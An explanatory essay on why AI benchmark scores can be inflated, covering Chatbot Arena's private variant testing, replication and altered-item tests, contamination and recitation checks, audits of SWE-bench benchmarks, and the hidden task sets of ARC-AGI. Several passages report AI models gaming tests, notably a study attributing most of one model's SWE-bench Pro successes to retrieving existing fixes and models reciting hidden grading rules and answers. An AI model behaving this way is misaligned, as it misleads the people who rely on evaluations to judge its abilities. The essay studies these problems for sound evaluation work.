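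The most detailed study of both problems is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, which examines Chatbot Arena. It combines records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The site let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see their ratings in private and withdraw them. To find these entries, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them, a method they acknowledge can misidentify a model. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the site's separate leaderboard for vision. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants before making a single model public, which ranked second.

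Some companies also received far more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from either company took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Entering more variants also brings in more prompts. When the researchers increased their own entries from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that runs its own model online sees every prompt the site sends to it, so it gets this data without having to request it.

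*The Leaderboard Illusion* tries to estimate how much developers gain on Chatbot Arena by entering many variants of a model and publishing the best. Its simulation is a poor guide, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The researchers also ran a small experiment on the site with their own models. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

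The study's last criticism concerns the removal of models from the site. The site's operators had listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement. The rating method can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired, but only if conditions stay similar and enough shared opponents remain. Users' prompts changed, however, with the proportion in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mixture of tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

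LMArena rejected much of this. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories entered more because they built more. It had also helped Cohere, the study's lead organisation, test nine unreleased models that year. It pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also said that open models made up 40.9% on its own figures, far more than the study implied. The disagreement over open models may be mostly about definitions, because the study puts fully open-source models in a separate group with 8.9% of the data, and adding that to the 29.7% gives 38.6%.

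LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, says that the researchers' figure depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed between variants. The gain from luck does grow slowly with the number of variants and shrink as votes accumulate, but it can still matter when the top scores are close together. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about ten. With that much error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points above their average. LMArena's smaller figure probably reflects the larger number of votes.

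New votes remove this kind of luck, because a model that was lucky in its first 3,000 battles is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next 3,000. But the company keeps the advantage of having picked, from 27 variants, the one that best suits the site's voters. LMArena sees nothing wrong with this, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thinks this reply misses the point. Voters on the site tend to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, so a company can select for those. He wanted the site to publish how many variants each company had tried and how the rejected ones had scored.

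The Llama 4 episode supports him. Meta entered a different version of the model from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Their rule against publishing scores for unreleased models was meant to prevent such confusion, but it does not stop a company from testing 27 variants, releasing the winner and reporting its score accurately.

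Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of a model that began as a private entry "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in after its release. It also now lists retired models publicly. Companies may still test several variants and get the results in private. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

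### When practice produces a real skill

LMArena says a chatbot's higher rating is not inflated if a company trains it on a million prompts from Arena and users then prefer its answers. The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models to suit millions of people. Such training is not cheating, because the rating is supposed to show which answers users prefer, and it has gone up because users prefer the chatbot's answers.

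Whiteson and colleagues would agree if such prompts are the target. They define fitting, which they consider always desirable, as adapting a system to the target distribution at the expense of other tasks. Overfitting, which they consider never desirable, is adapting it to the test at the expense of the target. By this standard, the flat MMLU scores in the Arena experiment do not prove that the gain was false, because the purpose of training on chat prompts was never to answer multiple-choice questions. A better check would use open-ended questions from people who do not visit Arena. If the trained model did no better on those, it would have learned the habits of Arena's users.

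The other answer is that the score is inflated because people infer too much from it. A good result on a hard test impresses them mainly because they take it as a sign of other abilities. As Chollet argued, skill gained from a million practice examples is poor evidence of those abilities. One system might score 80% on new tax returns after that much practice, and another might score the same after reading the tax code and ten examples. Anyone who treats the two scores as equal evidence of general ability will overrate the first system.

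It helps if the tester names the target before anyone sees the results, because a developer could otherwise redefine it afterwards as whatever the system does well. The target is easy to name for tax returns, but for general AI any set of practice tasks is at best a rough approximation to it. Whiteson and colleagues use the term "uncertainty overfitting" for the danger that a system will fit the tester's approximation very well and still fail on the real target. A firm that wants its tax returns done can therefore rely on the practised system's 80% score, but a forecaster judging how close machines are to general ability also needs to know how much practice went into it.

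## Checking whether a score is inflated

Outsiders seldom learn how much practice went into a system. They usually have the published score, the test items and paid access to the model. They can test the model on new, similar items, or change the old items slightly and see whether it still answers correctly. They can also search for the items in public web text or in the model's output, and check whether the test itself is sound. All of these checks can produce false alarms.

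### Writing the test again

The most direct check is to write a second test that is as hard as the first and that no system has seen. If a score is roughly ability minus difficulty plus preparation, the drop in score from the old test to the new one measures the preparation. However, it is very hard to make the two tests equally difficult.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. They collected 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

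Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about one point.

Ten years of tuning on the same pictures was the obvious suspect. But later models had been through more of that tuning, so they should have lost more, and in general they lost less. On ImageNet a model's new accuracy was close to

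new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

and on CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69, so each point gained on the old test was worth more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were harder. They admit that they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that costs every model about the same number of points.

They also showed how easily the choice of pictures could change the test's difficulty. Online workers had judged whether each candidate picture showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. The researchers used these judgments to build three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the version whose pictures 73% of workers had accepted on average, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower on the 85% version and 2.1 points higher on the 93% version. Anyone who had tested a single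 model on the 73% version would probably have blamed overfitting for the whole drop.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise for language models and took more care to match the difficulty of the original test. That test was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write new problems with the same number of steps, then discarded some so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The resulting test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. When 19 people tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were if anything slightly easier. Two early models trained only on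 data from before 2021 also did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drop on the new problems was 8 points. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them, while the scores of the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic barely changed. A score of 70% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of just under 2 points. An 8-point drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be.

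A new test that is as hard as the old one for people may still be harder for models. Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures as on the old ones, but models did worse. The leading models scored about the same on GSM1k as on the original test, which is better evidence that GSM1k was no harder for models, but a small difference in difficulty might not show up in the scores of models that already get about 95% right.

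Zhang and colleagues also found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems tended to lose more points on the new ones. The rank correlation was 0.6, so other causes, such as practice on similar problems, could also account for much of the loss. Phi-2, a small model with an inflated score, lost 6 points but still solved more than half the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting. The company is unlikely to have removed the old problems from the training data of its largest model alone, so the researchers suspect that strong models may have seen those problems too but can solve new ones just as well.

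A tester can allow for differences in difficulty between old and new items by also testing a model known not to have seen the old ones. *CoEval* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions and then tested it on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 |
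| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 |

The small model scored 9.5 points lower on the new questions before it had memorised anything, presumably because they were harder for it. Memorisation would then account for about 16 points of the later 26-point drop. This estimate depends on the reference model. It would be 22.5 points with GPT-4o mini as the reference, and an outsider rarely has a copy of the suspect model from before it was trained on the test. The training also taught the small model more than the test answers, since its score on the new questions rose by 21 points.

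A new test provides little evidence about whether scores on an old one are inflated unless the two have been matched. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and zero on a newer one, DeepSWE. The article suggests that some models had done too well on "easier, potentially contaminated benchmarks". Easiness and contamination are different explanations, and comparing unmatched tests can't separate them.

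### Changing the old items

Testers can alter an existing test, which takes less work than writing a new one. They can change the numbers in a problem, reword it or add a requirement. If a model solves the original but fails the altered version, it may have memorized the answer rather than learned the method.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two coding models' scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with their scores on altered versions of those tasks from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the grading to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

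These drops are larger than any in GSM1k, but the comparison controls less well for difficulty. An added requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and the comparison includes neither people nor a model known not to have been trained on the originals. Some of the changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames. A model that misses such an instruction may have memorised the original task, or it may just follow instructions unreliably, which is a separate weakness.

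The more an alteration changes the task, the weaker a drop in score is as evidence of memorisation. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found an average drop of 31.2% on coding problems, but their variants changed the reasoning the problems required. Even replacing the numbers in a sum can change its difficulty, because language models have more trouble with large numbers, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

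Extra difficulty is a less convincing explanation when a model follows a rule that it was never given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an earlier study, which found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden grading tests of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor never did. When the earlier researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. In the repeat, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on one for its predecessor. Some of these may be good guesses. For example, in one task the model listed the vocal ranges of the four parts in a choir, which are in any harmony textbook.

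### Looking for the items

Outsiders could check whether a model was trained on the test items by searching its training data, but developers rarely release it. Researchers instead search public collections of web text, assuming that developers used similar material. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found that 27.7% of MMLU's questions were contaminated in one such collection, DCLM-baseline. The figure for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, was 32.6%.

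A match shows that a developer could have picked up the item, not that a particular model trained on that page or remembered it. *IronLLM* (2026) rescored several benchmarks after removing the items that overlapped with the developers' own training data. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points, some of them upwards. This is reassuring, though the developers were checking their own model. Such searches also miss reworded questions, as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes, so a "clean" set may still contain contaminated items.

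The model's own output can be stronger evidence. In its other experiment, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested base models, which have had general training on text but have not yet been turned into assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next items of the test in order, with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced a misspelling of "example". Counting only exact matches of question and answer, the paper recovered 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from this model, but only 9.1% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

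A model's ability to recite test items is hard to explain unless it trained on them, but checking for recitation can give false alarms. WinoGrande, for example, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that has just read one can produce the other without having trained on it. All four models in the study appeared to recite 13% to 14% of the benchmark.

Recitation alone doesn't show how much a score is inflated. The researchers recalculated each model's results with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. But this method assumes that a model would have failed every item it can recite if it hadn't seen it before. ERNIE's GSM8k score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, yet the same figures imply that it correctly answered about 92% of the problems it could recite and about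 86.5% of the rest. If the rest were new to it and equally difficult, its GSM8k score was inflated by about five points rather than 74. If it had seen those too without reciting them, the inflation could be larger, and measuring it would require new problems.

### Auditing the questions and the grading

A score can also mislead because the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of AI programming after its release in August 2024, has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI made the benchmark by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier one and keeping the sound tasks.

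OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, or 27.6%. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found 59.4% of them defective. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required one particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. To pass one task, a program had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions.

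The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The defective tasks may therefore partly explain why the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a slowdown that looked like a limit of the models.

An audit of tasks that a model failed will find tests that are too strict but few that are too lax. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for lax tests by having a language model write extra ones, including some designed to catch plausible but wrong fixes. It strengthened the grading of 251 of the 500 tasks. The top five systems lost an average of 14.6 points, and the leader dropped to fifth place. Some of the extra tests may be too strict, although the researchers took steps to keep them from accepting only the reference solution.

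OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned an unstated parameter that the hidden tests required and roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given them away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many of the 500 tasks were affected. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from a copy of the benchmark. Either way, their scores would be a poor measure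 of how well they handle a company's private code.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. They found the same faults as in the older benchmark, along with misleading instructions and tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The other 445 tasks did not get this closer inspection, so the true share may be higher.

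These figures make the top score look suspicious. A pass rate of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, but if 249 are broken, only 482 are sound. The model must then have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 on the lower count. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix rather than working it out.

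OpenAI has an interest in the outcome of these audits because it competes on both benchmarks, and it decided which tasks to examine and when to declare a test unfit. But the findings were also awkward for OpenAI, which had built one of the benchmarks and recommended the other, and whose own model was among those that recited answers. The findings also have some outside support. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and SWE-ABS found serious faults in its grading by a different method.

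More outsiders could run such audits if developers published their models' answers to individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be normal practice, because readers can't tell from an average score whether a rise came from better models or leaked questions. To show that such releases are feasible, the paper presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

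### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks but thinks they can still be useful. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, because rankings, unlike scores, carry over to new data. This fits the ImageNet replication, where scores fell by more than ten points but the best model only slipped from first to third and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

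ImageNot was a harder test because it consisted of noisy web pictures and matched ImageNet only in the size of the dataset. Researchers retrained the leading ImageNet model designs on it, and their ranking stayed the same. If years of competition had merely fitted those designs to ImageNet's particular pictures, the ranking should have changed.

This helps a developer who is choosing between two designs. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares this use of a benchmark to a compass, which only has to point the right way. Someone who wants to know how close machines are to general ability also needs their absolute level. The ImageNet ranking would have been the same if the best model had scored 40% instead of 83%, and a ranking of today's language models would look the same whether the leader could do a tenth of human work or nearly all of it.

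The replications preserve a little more than the models' order, since a model well ahead on the old test was usually well ahead on the new one. But the size of the lead depends on the test. Two CIFAR-10 models 4.9 points apart on the old pictures were 10.3 points apart on the new ones. A forecaster who treats points as units of progress would infer about twice as much progress from the new test as from the old one. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same objection to most charts of benchmark scores over time.

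The ImageNot result also gives little reassurance about language models. Every design in that experiment learned from the same pictures, but nobody outside the companies can retrain commercial language models on the same data. Differences in training data can distort a comparison. The small model that memorised 200 science questions beat GPT-4o mini by 15.5 points on those questions but lost to it by 7 points on new ones.

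It is less clear how often this happens among leading models. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral's models were still among the strongest open ones after allowing for their overfitting. All of the top 30 systems changed rank under the stricter grading of *SWE-ABS*, but small changes are enough to reorder systems with close scores. Inflation of a few points can easily do the same, but it is unlikely to lift a weak model above a much stronger one.

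Hardt acknowledges this danger and proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that none has an advantage from having practised more. This should make the ranking fairer, but outsiders can do it only with models whose developers allow further training. The score would also then measure how well each model does after practice, so a tester who wanted to know how the models cope with unfamiliar work would still need tasks that none of them had practised.

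## Protecting a test from its users

Testers would rather stop developers from practising on a test in the first place, and the obvious way is to keep the items secret. This is difficult because somebody has to pay for the items, store them and show them to the systems being tested, and every score gives developers a little information about the items.

### Withholding the items

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy task, the rule might be that all the objects fall down. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge.

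Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe how they divided the 1,000 tasks. Developers can download 800 of them, half to learn the format from and half to check their own progress. The organisers keep the other 200, in two sets of 100. They use the private set for contests on Kaggle, where entrants submit a complete program. It runs for up to 12 hours without internet access, so it can't leak the tasks. Companies such as OpenAI offer their best models only as an online service. To test these, the organisers have to send tasks to the company's servers, so they use the second set, called semi-private, to keep the private tasks safe if there is a leak.

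Under this arrangement, the best private score understates what AI can do. In 2024 a contest entry could use about $10 of computing, while an entry on the semi-private leaderboard could use up to $10,000. Commercial models were never tested on the private set.

Hidden items are also hard for outsiders to audit. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tasks and grading code, which they can't do with a private set. Even the organisers can misread their own results. In 2024 they treated a system as overfitted if its scores on the public and semi-private tasks differed by more than 10 points. A program by Ekin Akyürek's team scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, so it would count as overfitted. But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues later acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that difficulty varied between the sets and that the public tasks had generally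 proved easier than the private ones. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore have come from this difference in difficulty rather than from overfitting.

### Limiting what a score gives away

Developers can learn about hidden test items from scores alone, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much they can learn. In a typical Kaggle contest of the time, entrants received the test examples without labels and submitted their guesses. The site scored some of the guesses on a public leaderboard during the contest and kept the rest for the final ranking.

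Suppose the labels are yes or no, and a cheat submits 400 lists of random answers. About half will score slightly above 50% by luck. The cheat keeps those and combines them by taking the majority answer for each example. If the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, the combined list should score about 57%, although the cheat has not looked at a single example. On the labels held back for the final ranking, it would still score about 50%. With k submissions and n labels, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

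Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often each team could submit. This works, but it also slows honest entrants, and a cheat can open more accounts. Kaggle also rounded scores to five decimal places, which hid nothing in this example, because one label in 4,000 changes the score by 0.00025. To make much difference, Kaggle would have to round to about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

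Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one reported:

1. The organisers choose a margin, say one percentage point.
2. The first entry gets its score, rounded to the nearest point.
3. For each later entry, the program works out the score privately and compares it with the best score reported so far.
4. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the program reports it, again rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

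If a team's first entry scores 71.3%, the team sees 71%. It still sees 71% if a later entry scores 71.8% or 60%. An entry that scores 72.4% beats 71% by more than a point, so the team sees 72%.

The Ladder works by reducing the number of possible sequences of answers, since a large number of them weakened the guarantee in Dwork and colleagues' argument. With a margin of one point, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries the team submits, and between rises the team learns only that it has not improved enough. This also defeats the coin-toss attack, because each lucky list that raises the reported score makes the next list less likely to raise it.

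Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported score will very probably differ from the true accuracy of the team's best entry so far by no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of entries and n the number of items. On a test of 10,000 items, going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies this error by only about 1.1, whereas the false gain from the coin-toss attack becomes ten times as large. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as many items. They also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n), so there is some room for improvement but not a great deal.

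The guarantee holds even if entrants are dishonest, but it assumes that the items are independent samples from the source the score is meant to represent, and that entrants learn about the hidden answers only through their scores. Contamination would break the second assumption. Each team must also have only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team that cheated by using ten accounts would force the organisers to use about ten times as many items.

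The guarantee is also weak for tests of ordinary size. With 1,000 entries on 10,000 items, the full formula allows an error of about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. With 100 items, the size of ARC-AGI's private set, it guarantees nothing useful. These are worst cases, and real contests are usually much milder. When Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, so honest teams lost little, but that contest had shown little overfitting to begin with. They suggest that reusing a test often does little harm because developers who care only whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

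### Who holds the answers

These protections don't help if a developer already has the test items. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. In December, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its new model o3. OpenAI's role in funding the benchmark became public only then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* says that most contributors had understood that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

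Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, the core of the benchmark. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for this before the November launch and received an answer in time for the o3 announcement, but even then it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying for their work, although the agreement had always allowed Epoch AI to tell them.

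OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and denied using them to guide o3's development. The denial may well be true, since the problems were only a few months old, but outsiders can't check it. A company can also gain from a test without training on it, for instance by using the scores to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements from the start. For the 50 holdout problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is an improvement, but it has two limits. A score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven points, and a company that has the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

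Money from elsewhere would have avoided the conflict, and Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a later $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to improve FrontierMath. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs ARC-AGI, also takes money from the industry it tests. When it announced five AI companies as sponsors of its third edition, it also announced a panel of academics to audit how it verifies scores. Sponsorship doesn't have to give a company access to the hidden tasks, and an outside audit makes the foundation's claims easier to trust.

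### Four contests on the same hidden tasks

The first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Other teams used variations on the same method, and together the entrants solved 49%. Brute-force search could therefore solve nearly half the test with little of the flexible reasoning the test was meant to measure.

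By the end of 2023 the best score was 33%. The 2024 contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, but no team did. The ARChitects won the contest with 53.5%. MindsAI had scored 55.5% but would not publish its method, so it couldn't win a prize. Both teams used test-time training, in which the program adjusts its model to the examples in each task before it answers. The two-point difference between them means little, because a score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of five points.

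All four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Chollet and colleagues considered this a serious risk, since each score could reveal something about the tasks. Some evidence suggests that it did little damage. The ARChitects' program later scored 56.0% on the semi-private tasks, which the organisers added only in mid-2024 and did not use to score contest entries. If its private score had come largely from leaked information, it should have done worse on these tasks. The 2020 winner scored 17.0% on them, close to its original 20%. Neither comparison is conclusive, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

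A few weeks after the 2024 contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the semi-private set, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task. The first two people to try the private tasks had scored 97% and 98%, so the test had little room left to distinguish better systems.

The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used tasks with several interacting rules, which were harder to solve by brute force. Each hidden set now had 120 tasks. Entrants saw their scores on the semi-private set during the contest, and the organisers used the private set only for the final ranking. They matched the sets so that people's average success rates differed by no more than one percentage point. To measure those rates while keeping the tasks secret, they rented computers and tested more than 400 people in person, according to AI Engineer. Participants received at least $115 for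 a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

In May 2025 the best score on the semi-private set was 3.0%, achieved by o3 among others. That year's contest drew 1,455 teams, and NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), NVARC built on the ARChitects' earlier program and made heavy use of synthetic data, meaning practice tasks generated by computer. Commercial models soon did better. In December, ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Meanwhile, software from a company called Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. By July 2026 the best frontier model had reached 92.5%.

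### Better reasoning or better practice

Scores on tasks that developers had never seen rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, but ARC Prize doubts that a greater ability to solve unfamiliar problems fully explains the rise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get such a rise by practice. The developer asks a model to invent new grid tasks and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process. After millions of such tasks, a hidden task is likely to resemble one the model has already practised.

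The foundation believes that something like this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it cites a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had been given grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers, so it had evidently learned about ARC-AGI in training. But it could have picked up the colours without special practice, because the public tasks had been online since 2019, along with a great deal of code and discussion about them. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much such knowledge raised the scores.

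The results of small specialised systems are better evidence that preparation can raise the score. NVARC's model had only four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Another 2025 entry, the Tiny Recursive Model, had seven million, far too few to hold a conversation. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 45% on ARC-AGI-1. A high score on these tests doesn't require much general ability, though it may reflect such ability in a large model that nobody built for grid puzzles.

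The rival explanation is that models became better at reasoning in general. Practice alone doesn't explain the timing very well. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024 and still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, although its public tasks were available for practice the whole time. Scores rose sharply when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Those models also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at a leading programming contest. ARC Prize accepts that this was real progress. However, a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, as it can for ARC tasks, so companies can train models on all three in much the same way. Success in them is good evidence of skill at problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

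Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice on look-alike tasks helps a model more if it can already reason, because it can then generate correct solutions to learn from and adapt what it has learned to tasks that are only roughly similar. Nobody has separated the two effects. Doing so would require two versions of the same model, one trained without any grid puzzles, and only the companies could make them.

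### Hidden tasks in a known format

Developers can practise for a private test set without seeing its tasks. They know the grid size, the number of colours and the kinds of rule to expect, because the organisers publish examples to show entrants what is required. Researchers had already released a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks in 2024. The design of ARC-AGI-2 may have made such practice more effective. Its designers wanted scores on the public tasks to predict scores on the hidden ones, so they made the two sets as similar as they could. As a result, a system that has mastered the public tasks is well prepared for the private ones.

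They did the opposite in the third edition. ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions, so the system has to play them to find out what the controls do and how to win. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. ARC Prize refuses to list scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

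When the hidden games differ from the public ones, entrants can no longer estimate their own progress. ARC Prize reports that one prizewinner in the 2026 contest found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the score on the hidden ones. Making the sets different also gives the test only limited protection, because anyone can read the description of the games and build thousands more in the same style. The official leaderboard covers only systems that have had no special preparation for ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation can't inspect how a company trained its model.

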